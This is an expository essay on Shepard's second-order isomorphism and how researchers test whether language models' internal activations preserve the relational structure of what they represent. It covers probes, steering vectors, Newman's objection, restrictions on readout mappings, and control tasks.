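# Testing whether neural networks preserve the relational structure of what they represent

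## What Shepard's criterion asks of a representation

A second-order isomorphism is a match between the relations among a set of objects and the relations among the internal states that represent them. The American cognitive scientist Roger Shepard proposed in 1968 that mental representations relate to the world in this way, and in 1970 he and Susan Chipman tested the proposal on people's knowledge of the shapes of US states. In their example, the internal state that represents a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

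Shepard and Chipman were writing about human minds, but their criterion applies to any system with internal states. Researchers now use it on artificial neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Networks are easier to test than people in one respect, because their internal states are lists of numbers that an experimenter can copy and compare.

Shepard's proposal departed from a view going back to Aristotle, that an internal state represents an object by resembling it, so that the representation of a tomato shares some of the tomato's redness and roundness. No one now holds this view literally, but a milder version survives in theories that vision produces a geometrical replica of the scene. Something must still recognise the replica of a square as a square, so this kind of resemblance "merely postpones the problem", as *Renewing the respect for similarity* puts it.

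### The shapes of fifteen states

Shepard and Chipman (1970), in *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations*, asked people how similar fifteen US states (105 pairs) are in shape. Participants saw the outlines in one condition, but in the other they saw only the names and had to compare the shapes from imagination.

Shepard and Chipman analyzed the answers with multidimensional scaling, which Shepard had helped invent at Bell Labs. The technique takes a table of pairwise similarities and places one point per item, so that similar items are close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The layouts were surprisingly consistent across participants, and states of similar elongation lay near one another. The layout from the names was nearly the same as the layout from the outlines.

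The written word "Colorado" doesn't show the state's shape, so people who worked from names must have relied on stored representations. The relations among those representations were nearly the same as the relations among outlines people could see. Both layouts also corresponded to the actual shapes of the states on the map, which ties the stored representations to the world. Agreement between the two tasks would not be enough to do this, since a person could bring the same mistaken ideas about geography to both.

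The result does not establish the format of the stored items. They might be picture-like or not, as long as the relations among them are preserved. Hinton made the same point about Shepard's later experiments on imagined rotation, where reaction times showed that an internal state passed through intermediate steps as an imagined object turned. He noted that a close match between internal and external changes does not show that the internal state has the spatial form of the object, and he credited Shepard with recognising this.

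The basic finding has a modern counterpart. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that people's similarity judgements of sentences closely match their judgements of images, and that the sentence judgements also predict brain responses in a separate group viewing natural scenes.

In their 1970 experiment, Shepard and Chipman observed participants' judgements rather than their internal states, and the participants themselves decided what counted as "close" for two remembered shapes. An experimenter who reads states directly out of a network has no participant to decide this, so she must choose the relation between internal states herself.

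### Edelman's theory of shape

Shepard and Chipman offered a criterion but no mechanism, and *Representation is representation of similarities* (Edelman, 1998) supplied one for vision. It describes representation as a mapping between two spaces. In the first, each object is a point whose coordinates are the parameters that generate its shape, such as leg length and neck thickness for four-legged animals. The second space is internal to the observer, and each perceived shape is a point in it. The question is then how much of the arrangement of points in the first space the mapping preserves in the second.

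Edelman distinguished several degrees to which a representation can preserve the relations between objects. At a minimum, different objects must produce different internal states. This lets an observer tell objects apart but gives no basis for dealing with a new one, because the states indicate only which object is present. A better mapping also preserves nearest neighbours, so that the object most similar to a horse produces the internal state closest to the horse's. The most faithful mapping preserves the rank order of all the distances between objects, and that order alone is enough to recover their original arrangement, apart from its overall size and orientation.

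Edelman's mechanism, which he called a Chorus of prototypes, is a bank of classifiers. Each classifier learns to respond to one reference shape from any viewpoint, and its response weakens gradually as a shape becomes less like the reference. Together, the responses locate a new shape relative to the reference shapes. The bank can represent a giraffe without a giraffe classifier, for example, because a giraffe activates both the camel and leopard classifiers. Each response is in a sense a feature of the stimulus, its similarity to one reference shape, so Edelman's theory builds structure out of features, but representing the shape takes the whole pattern of similarities.

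Edelman also reported evidence from people. He and Florin Cutzu generated three-dimensional animal-like shapes by computer and arranged them in a definite pattern in parameter space. They measured perceived similarity through response times and errors, then used multidimensional scaling to recover a layout. In one experiment this layout agreed with the true one at 0.99 on a coefficient of congruence, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is less impressive than it looks, because shuffling the order of the points still gave 0.86 on average. Scores from shuffled labels form a permutation null, which readers need in order to tell an impressive match from an ordinary one. The difference was clearer on a second measure, the mismatch with the true layout after the best possible rotation and rescaling, which was 0.66 for the recovered layout and about 3.14 for shuffled points. Recovery was consistently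 worse for nonsense objects, made by moving all the parts of an animal to a common centre.

### The exact form and the graded form

*Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory* (Luchins and Luchins, 1999) explains that "isomorphism" literally means sameness of form. In a *first-order isomorphism*, an internal state shares the form of the object it represents. A *second-order isomorphism* holds between the relations among several objects and the relations among their internal states, so the concept applies only to a set of states, not to a single state.

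To state the condition exactly, let f be a mapping that assigns an internal state f(x) to each object x in some set. Let R be a relation among the objects and S a relation among the states. The mapping preserves R when, for every x and y in the set,

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y)).

Suppose the objects are cities and R is "lies north of". The internal states are lists of numbers, and S is "has a larger first number than". The condition then holds if one city's first number is larger than another's exactly when that city lies further north. Both halves of the "if and only if" are needed, because if S only had to hold wherever R does, a relation that held between all states would pass.

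In mathematics, an isomorphism must also be one-to-one, so that no two objects share a state. Philosophers often use a looser term, *structural correspondence*. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines it as a relation-preserving map, which assigns internal states to external entities so that relations among the states mirror a pattern of relations among the entities.

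Real systems rarely meet the exact condition, and Shepard did not ask them to. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes him as requiring that relations among imagined objects "must to some degree mirror" the relations among the same objects as perceived. The usual graded version works with distances. Write d for distance among objects and D for distance among states. Then for any two pairs of objects,

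d(x, y) < d(u, v) if and only if D(f(x), f(y)) < D(f(u), f(v)).

Only the order of the distances matters, so a mapping can stretch the whole arrangement, or stretch long distances more than short ones, and still meet the criterion. Fifteen states give 105 distances, which can be compared with one another in 5,460 pairs. No person or network gets every comparison right, so experimenters report how closely the two orderings agree. They usually use a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. *The topology of representational geometry* traces representational similarity analysis, the standard method of this kind in neuroscience, to Shepard and Chipman's proposal.

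### Relations other than distance

Shepard and Chipman wrote about relations in general, but distance is so convenient that it is easily mistaken for the whole criterion. *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations* (2003), for example, defines second-order isomorphism as a correspondence between one set of similarities and another. In the formula above, S can be any relation among internal states, and it need not be the same kind of relation as R.

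Williams illustrates this with place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that are active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, and so tend to be active together. The external relation is spatial, and the internal one is which cells excite which. In a network, S might be an ordering along some direction, as with the cities. It might be the containment of one region of states within another, which could mirror the way that dogs are a kind of animal. Or it might concern the differences between states, regardless of the distance between them. In a well-known early result that Williams cites, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got roughly the vector for "queen".

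Two commentaries published alongside Edelman's article are relevant to this choice. Gregson (1998), in *Metric assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient to describe similarities*, objected that models without a metric space describe human similarity judgements better than Edelman's do. One reason is that distances are symmetric, while people's judgements of similarity often are not. Edelman proposed handling the asymmetry by weighting the features of the object that serves as the standard of comparison. Still, the objection is a good reason not to assume that a failure to match distances is a failure to match structure.

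Hahn and Chater (1998) argued in *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* that similarity "in the world" has no clear definition, so the supposed mapping between world and representation is really between two descriptions. This seems right. Researchers compare a network with a table of coordinates, road distances or travel times rather than with geography itself, and which cities count as close may depend on the table. This does not make the comparison worthless, but a claim of correspondence is incomplete unless researchers specify both the description of the world and the relation in the network.

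### Reading a network's internal states

A neural network passes numbers through a series of *layers*, each made up of units. Each unit combines the numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts those weights.

The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*. Williams describes the usual picture, in which a layer with n units defines a space of n dimensions and an activation is one point in it. "Closer to" and "farther along" then have their ordinary geometrical meanings, although n may be in the thousands. Activations are the internal states to which f assigns objects. The experimenter has some choice about which activation to use, since "the state for Oslo" depends on the sentence containing the name, the layer, and the position in the text where she takes the reading.

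A *language model* is a network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During its main phase of training, it processes an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure favors an internal arrangement of cities that matches the map only insofar as the arrangement helps predict text. A match is therefore worth explaining, though the model may have learned the structure of the text rather than that of the world.

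A *feature* is a property of the input or the world that activations may encode, such as a city's latitude or the colour of a disc on a square of a game board. Much current work assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of recovering them. One is to train a probe on labelled examples. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

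A *probe* is a small model that predicts a feature from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. The experimenter fits the weights on some inputs and checks the predictions on others. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but they don't show that the model itself extracts it.

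Experimenters address that question with an *intervention*, in which they change activations while the model is running and observe what happens to the output. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on models solving problems about relations, and found evidence that the models represented the relational structure separately from the identity of the entities in it. A common tool is the steering vector, which is the average activation over texts that express some concept minus the average over texts that do not. If adding the vector makes the model start writing about boiling water, the vector has probably captured something that the model uses for boiling water.

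### Features without structure, and structure without shared features

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked how a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, relates words about water to temperatures. They made steering vectors for 18 water words, from "ice" to "steam", and for each degree Celsius from −20 to 110. The relation could be first-order, meaning that a step from icy to boiling water points in the same direction as a step from 1 °C to 100 °C. Or it could be second-order, meaning that the steps point in unrelated directions, but the pattern of similarity among the water steps matches the pattern among the temperature steps.

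The evidence favoured the second. Corresponding steps were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet the two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62. Shuffling the labels gave an average correlation of 0.31, and only one shuffle in twenty exceeded 0.41. Both patterns come from inside the model, so the result shows that two of its internal arrangements are similar. Testing whether either one matches real temperatures requires another comparison.

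Cowley and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to list the twenty features most active for "boiling water" and the twenty most active for "100 °C". The two lists shared no features. Anyone who looked only for shared features would have concluded that the model represents the two concepts separately.

For the opposite case, take a system with fifteen units that represents each of fifteen US states by switching on one unit and leaving the rest off. A linear probe can fit any property of these states perfectly, such as area, elongation or length of coastline, by giving each unit a weight equal to its state's value. But the representations of any two states are equally far apart, so Colorado is no closer to Wyoming than to Florida. The system meets only Edelman's minimum, which is that distinct objects have distinct representations. An experimenter would discover this by testing the probe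 on states left out of the fitting, because the fit doesn't constrain the weights for those states' units.

Such a check makes a feature test considerably stronger, and the line between features and structure is not perfectly sharp. If a linear probe predicts the latitude of unseen cities, the activations preserve at least a rough north–south ordering along one direction, which is a relation among states. But this is only one relation, and the probe was fitted to find it. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), most probing studies report only accuracy and typically train a separate probe for each concept, as if the concepts were independent. Studies designed this way do not examine the relations between concepts.

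Williams argues that correspondences are too common to establish representation by themselves. A system represents a structure only if it exploits the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how well the correspondence holds. Much of the dispute over whether language models contain "world models" arises because people disagree about how many of these conditions the term requires. Yildirim and Paul, whom Williams quotes, apply it to representations that preserve the structure of the real world and also affect behaviour. Others mean less by it and may offer only a successful probe as evidence. Showing that a network tracks the structure of the things it represents requires more than showing that features are present.

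## Choosing the relations and limiting the allowed mappings

The condition for an isomorphism contains a mapping f from objects to internal states, a relation R among the objects and a relation S among the states. An experimenter who can choose these after seeing the activations can always make the condition hold, whatever the network has learned, so she has to fix them before measuring anything. This argument began almost a century ago as an objection to a theory about physics.

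### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that on this view we know almost nothing about it. By "the same structure" both meant an exact, one-to-one isomorphism. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

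A bare list of pairs counts as a relation, so an experimenter can construct a relation between distinct activations to match any relation between the things they represent. Suppose a network produces four different activations, o, b, r and t, for the names Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis, listed here from north to south. The network could have random weights and never have processed any text. Let S be the relation that holds for (o, b), (o, r), (o, t), (b, r), (b, t) and (r, t), and for no other pair. Then S holds between two activations exactly when the first city lies north of the second. The correspondence is perfect only because the experimenter copied S from the map, and she could have copied the order of the cities' populations in the same way.

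Newman argued that any collection of things can be organised to have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things. So the claim "some relation among these states mirrors the map" is true of every network with enough distinct states, and it gives no information beyond the number of states.

Newman showed that it doesn't help to exclude relations like S as improper. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and "real" otherwise. In his example, a structure links an object a to each of three others, α, β and γ. A list of pairs would produce this structure, but so would the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is real by his definition. The same method works for any number of objects. That leaves only a distinction between important and trivial relations, and Newman saw no way to judge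 a relation's importance when all we know about it is which things it relates.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman of April 1928, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He wrote that his statements were "either false or trivial" and that he had not really meant them. He had been assuming all along that at least one relation, a kind of overlap in space and time, could hold between perceived and unperceived events and was itself perceptible. Rudolf Carnap ran into the same problem in his own work of 1928 and tried to solve it by making the class of "founded" relations, roughly the natural and experienceable ones, a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this solution, and they seem right to, since we can't tell from logic alone which relations are natural.

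### Specifying the relation

Philosophers still dispute how much of Russell's position survives Newman's objection. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that a structural realist can avoid the objection by taking relations "in intension", as conditions rather than lists of pairs. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the triviality charge does not show that structural claims are uninformative.

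Someone testing a network doesn't need to settle this dispute. Russell had no access to the relations among unperceived events, but she can inspect every activation and say which relation she means before she looks at where the cities fall. Newman's objection allows for this, because he wrote that the important statements about structure concern the structure that a "given, definite, relation" sets up. Suppose she specifies that S will compare straight-line distances between activations. Four activations have six distances between them, which can be ordered in 720 ways. Only one of those orders matches the map, so a network with random weights will probably fail the test.

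Jiaang Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) made this reply for language models in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*. They compared the activations of 14 models with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. In the main task, they took a brain response to one of 1,291 words from a Harry Potter text and tested whether the right word was among the ten nearest in the model's space. The best models achieved this up to about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance. A set of static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, scored less than 7%. The match improved as models got larger.

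In reply to Newman's objection, they accepted that the existence of *some* matching relation is trivial, but said their claim concerned two specific relations, the nearest-neighbour graphs of the model and of the brain data, which link each word to the words closest to it. This is enough to answer the objection. They also said that the two relations are the same relation, and that Newman himself had proposed this as a remedy. The reply doesn't need this second claim, because Newman asked for a definite relation that we know independently, and his definition of structure lets R and S differ in kind, as they do for place cells.

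After specifying the relation, researchers must still decide which mappings to allow. A model's activations and a brain scan have different axes, so researchers have to fit a map from one to the other before they can look for neighbours across the two spaces. Jiaang Li and colleagues used two methods that fit such a map and one that doesn't. Procrustes analysis can only shift, rotate and rescale one arrangement to fit the other, which preserves the order of its distances. Ridge regression can also stretch and flatten it. The third method, representational similarity analysis, compares the distances within each space and needs no map. All three methods showed the same improvement with model size, so the flexibility of the maps is unlikely to explain it.

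Newman's problem returns if the map is flexible enough. A relation measured after applying a map is still a relation among the original states, so choosing the map freely is as bad as choosing S freely. For example, an experimenter who may use any map can use a lookup table that sends each activation to its city's coordinates, and the distances will then match perfectly. Allowing only linear maps doesn't always prevent this, because when activations have more dimensions than there are cities, some linear map will usually send the cities' activations to whatever positions the experimenter wants.

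### A definition of "world model"

Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, include a restriction on mappings in their definition. They begin with a world W, which can be anything on which one can define a function. An *observation function* α turns the world into input data X. If W contains people with opinions about products, for example, α covers the whole process that turns those opinions into the text of reviews. The network turns X into activations Z at a chosen layer, and then turns Z into an output Y. The mapping f from objects to internal states is α followed by the part of the network that computes Z.

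The world model itself is a vector space M, a simplified picture of the world. Two functions lead to it. A *modelling function* φ goes straight from W to M and defines the simplification. A *readout* g goes from Z to M. The activations contain the world model if, for every state w of the world,

g(f(w)) = φ(w).

Mathematicians call this a commuting diagram, meaning that going from W to M directly gives the same result as going through the data and the network. Real networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Kenneth Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, where what counts as good depends on the context.

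Without further restrictions, the equation is trivial to satisfy, since one could pick any g and define φ as the result. The experimenter must therefore restrict both functions beforehand to classes of simple functions. If g has to be linear, it is an ordinary linear probe. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because we seldom have a mathematical description of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues suggest allowing functions that a person can understand, but admit this class is vague.

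The main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units was an excellent predictor of whether a review was positive or negative. In this example, M is the writer's sentiment, φ is a human labeller's judgement, and g gives that unit's value.

The definition so far admits uninteresting cases, which three further conditions address. A world model is *learned* if no function from the same simple class can read M directly off the input. This condition can be hard to meet because data often already contain a simple model of the world. For instance, counts of which words occur together have linear projections that roughly capture geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that language models represent places and dates linearly, but Kenneth Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned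 this. Or suppose an observer records a single number at each step from a hidden system with n variables. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 consecutive records are enough to reconstruct the system's whole dynamics, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained to predict the next record might therefore contain a model of the full system only because its input did.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read M off the output. If engineers train a network to label sentiment, nobody should be surprised to find sentiment in its middle layers. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

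A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. In the complete version, the value of M determines the entire output, though Kenneth Li and colleagues think this unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that M determine some varying aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues provided evidence for the weaker version by intervening on the sentiment unit. The network wrote negative reviews when they held the unit at zero and positive reviews when they held it at one, so the unit determined the tone, though not the next character. If any of these conditions holds only for some inputs, the world model is *local*. Kenneth Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have local world models at best.

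The definition includes no relations among the objects in W, so a single feature such as sentiment satisfies it. Relations enter only through the choice of M. If M is a two-dimensional map and g recovers every city's position, then distances between the readouts match distances between the cities. Distances between the activations may not match, since two cities can be close together in M and far apart in Z when g uses only two directions in Z.

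In the system with one unit for each of fifteen US states, the activations are all equally far apart, yet a linear readout satisfies the equation for all fifteen. If the system's input also has one unit per state, the "learned" condition excludes it. But a linear function of such inputs can produce any M for those fifteen states, so the condition would also exclude every other network with the same input, however good its internal map. The definition is only informative when the equation has to hold for more items than the readout could fit to arbitrary values.

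Kenneth Li and colleagues deliberately leave actions and their consequences out of what they call a world model. Their world model represents the current state of things, so a network can have one without representing what would follow from a move in a game or a turn at a junction. They also do not treat good performance as proof of a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

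### When mappings are unrestricted

The usual choice, a linear g, assumes that networks store information linearly. If they sometimes don't, a linear g will miss some of the structure, which is a reason to try a more flexible one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates the effect of allowing more flexible mappings. It studies *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm, but its result is relevant to any test that involves a fitted mapping.

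In one of their tasks, the network reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm uses one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, to pick the answer. To test whether a network works this way, the experimenter runs it on two sentences. She takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable in one sentence, inserts it into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. She finds the relevant part by fitting an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.

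Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
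- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from it. If every output is reachable, the map can send the altered activation to one that gives the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge settings where the second or third fails. They describe the perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting.

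An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so they also tried to train some. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task with the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy, even though these models had learned nothing and did not meet the fifth assumption. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to matching perfectly only once training was complete.

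Testing on sentences with new names exposed the problem. The non-linear map failed on these sentences, although it had done well on new sentences with names from the training set. Holding out sentences alone had therefore not been enough.

The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss information, unrestricted maps can match anything, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between. Sutter and colleagues note that the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which might suggest preferring linear maps, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it too was partly learning the task.

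*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That favours linear maps as a default. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps find spurious pathways, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the experimenter was looking for. In one of its tests, the gender of a subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

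### Readouts that survive a change of coordinates

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) offers a principle for choosing the class of readouts. Suppose two language models each compute next-token scores by multiplying their final activation by their own weight matrix, and the scores are identical for every token on every input. Lee and Kondor proved that one model's final activations are then an invertible linear transformation of the other's, provided that both sets of activations have the same number of dimensions and span all of them, and that no dimensions are lost in the multiplication. If the models also add a constant to each score, the linear transformation may be followed by a shift, and the combination is called an *affine map*.

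We can't tell from a model's outputs which of the two coordinate systems it has. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a class of probes can read a property from one model, the same class can read it from the other. Probes that look at a single unit fail this requirement, because one unit in the first model may be a mixture of many in the second. The class of all continuous functions meets it but is far too flexible, so they also require the class to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which limits how much a probe can learn by itself. They proved that the only non-trivial classes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

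Quadratic probes come next and can capture products of units, but a full quadratic probe on 1,000 units has about 500,000 coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore tested a compact version that is also stable under changes of coordinates. On a task that required comparing two tokens, it beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20 percentage points in AUROC, a standard measure of classification performance. Their principle divides the gap between linear and unrestricted readouts into definite steps, but it only partly resolves the dilemma because it doesn't determine which step to stop at.

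The theorem also implies that two models with identical outputs can have different nearest neighbours for the same item, which is a problem for tests based on distance. For example, if three final activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is closer to the second than to the third. Multiplying every first coordinate by ten and dividing the corresponding output weights by ten leaves every score unchanged, but the first activation is now closer to the third. Lee and Kondor's theorem covers only the final layer, but it is a reason to choose the relations and the allowed mappings together, because the more a mapping can change, the fewer relations are left to test.

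| Mappings allowed | What they can change | What they always preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | Position, orientation and overall size | The order of distances; angles between steps |
| Invertible affine maps | Distances and angles as well | Straight lines; equality between steps, as in "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" |
| Any reversible function | Nearly everything | Only which states are distinct |

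The last row is the minimum on Edelman's scale, and it is also all that remains in Newman's example.

### What to state before measuring

Suppose a tester wants to claim that a language model represents the layout of European cities. She chooses the cities, the sentences that name them, and which cities to hold out when fitting the mapping. The experiment with the names shows why the last choice matters. If she fits the mapping on sentences about Oslo, new sentences about Oslo test it only weakly. Holding out whole cities is a better test, and holding out whole regions is better still.

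The researcher then needs a relation between the cities, such as distance over the ground or travel time, and a relation between the activations, such as straight-line distance, the angle between vectors, or order along some direction. She should also specify which class of mappings she will allow between the two, how large that class is, and how she will fit the mapping. She has to choose a relation that those mappings could fail to reproduce. If she permits affine maps, for instance, she can't present the resulting distances as ones the model already had, because affine maps can change distances.

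Testing many layers and positions in the text makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If a model has 32 layers and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 80% if the layers are independent. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A researcher can avoid the problem by naming a layer in advance or by choosing one on a separate set of cities.

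Finally, she must say what result she would expect if the claim were false. Williams lists pure coincidence among the rival explanations of a correspondence, and shuffling the city labels tests for that. Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a flexible mapping is supplying structure that the network lacks, so she should also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. She can use static embeddings as a third comparison, to measure how much of the structure word statistics alone would supply. Each comparison she uses must have the same choice of layers and the same fitting as the real network, or the real network will have had more chances to score well.

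## Testing whether features can be decoded

Much of the evidence that language models represent the world comes from probes. But a probe can succeed even when the activations preserve no relations among the items, as it did in the system with one unit for each US state. How much we can infer about structure from its success depends on which items the experimenter holds out and what she compares the score with.

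### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations contain the locations of places. She runs each place name through the model and saves the activation from one layer, usually at the last token of the name, because that is the first position where the activation can depend on the whole name. The activations form a table A, with a row for each place and a column for each unit. The true latitudes and longitudes form a second table, Y.

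She sets some of the places aside and fits the probe to the rest. With thousands of units to draw on, a linear probe can exploit accidental patterns in the training places. Researchers usually limit this with *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ determines how heavily. She chooses λ using only the training places, by leaving some of them out and checking which value gives the best predictions for them. A probe often also has an *intercept*, an unpenalised constant added to every prediction.

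She then scores the predictions for the places she set aside. The usual score for numerical properties is R², which is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For yes-or-no properties, researchers use accuracy or AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

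### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A probe may score well on held-out items more because of what the probe itself has learned than because of what the network represents. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. It then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, used that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned random labels, so a probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The resulting measure, *selectivity*, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

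A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on tagging but also 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached most of its tagging accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

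Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline, but objects that the control task is easier than the task it is supposed to match, because it always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and reports that, unlike selectivity, this doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

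Control tasks are still in use, sometimes in a more specific form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they relied on more than position.

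*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode the property. That may be right, but a network can encode a property of every item without arranging the items in any order.

### Four towns on a road

Suppose towns A, B, C and D lie along a road at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres. A network represents them with a *one-hot* code, which has one unit for each town, as the earlier system had one for each state.

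| Town | Position on the road (km) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| C | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| D | 7 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear probe with weights 0, 1, 3 and 7 decodes each town's position exactly. But the activations for any two towns are √2 apart, so A is as far from B as it is from D. The order of the towns and the gaps between them are only in the probe's weights, because the experimenter fitted the probe to the true positions. If the towns were at 7, 0, 3 and 1 instead, a probe with those weights would fit the same activations just as well.

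Suppose she fits the probe to A, B and C only, with a free intercept. D's unit is off for all three, so the training data don't constrain its weight. The ridge penalty sets that weight to zero, which makes the prediction for D equal to the intercept. The penalty also makes the intercept equal to the mean of the three training positions, (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33, because this keeps the other weights as small as possible. The probe therefore places D between B and C, although D is 4 km beyond C, and it would make the same prediction wherever D was.

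A second network has a single unit whose activation is half the town's position, so its activations for A, B, C and D are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. A probe fitted to A, B and C with a very small penalty learns to double the activation, and predicts almost exactly 7 for D. Both networks pass when the experimenter tests the towns she used for fitting, but only the second passes on a new town.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

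*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) introduced terms for this difference. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can read from the activations, such as whether the current word is "cat". The states for different properties need not have any particular geometric relation to each other. A *value-coding* feature is a real number, such as a coordinate or an angle, that a linear probe can approximate. Value-coding features for latitude and longitude together form a map.

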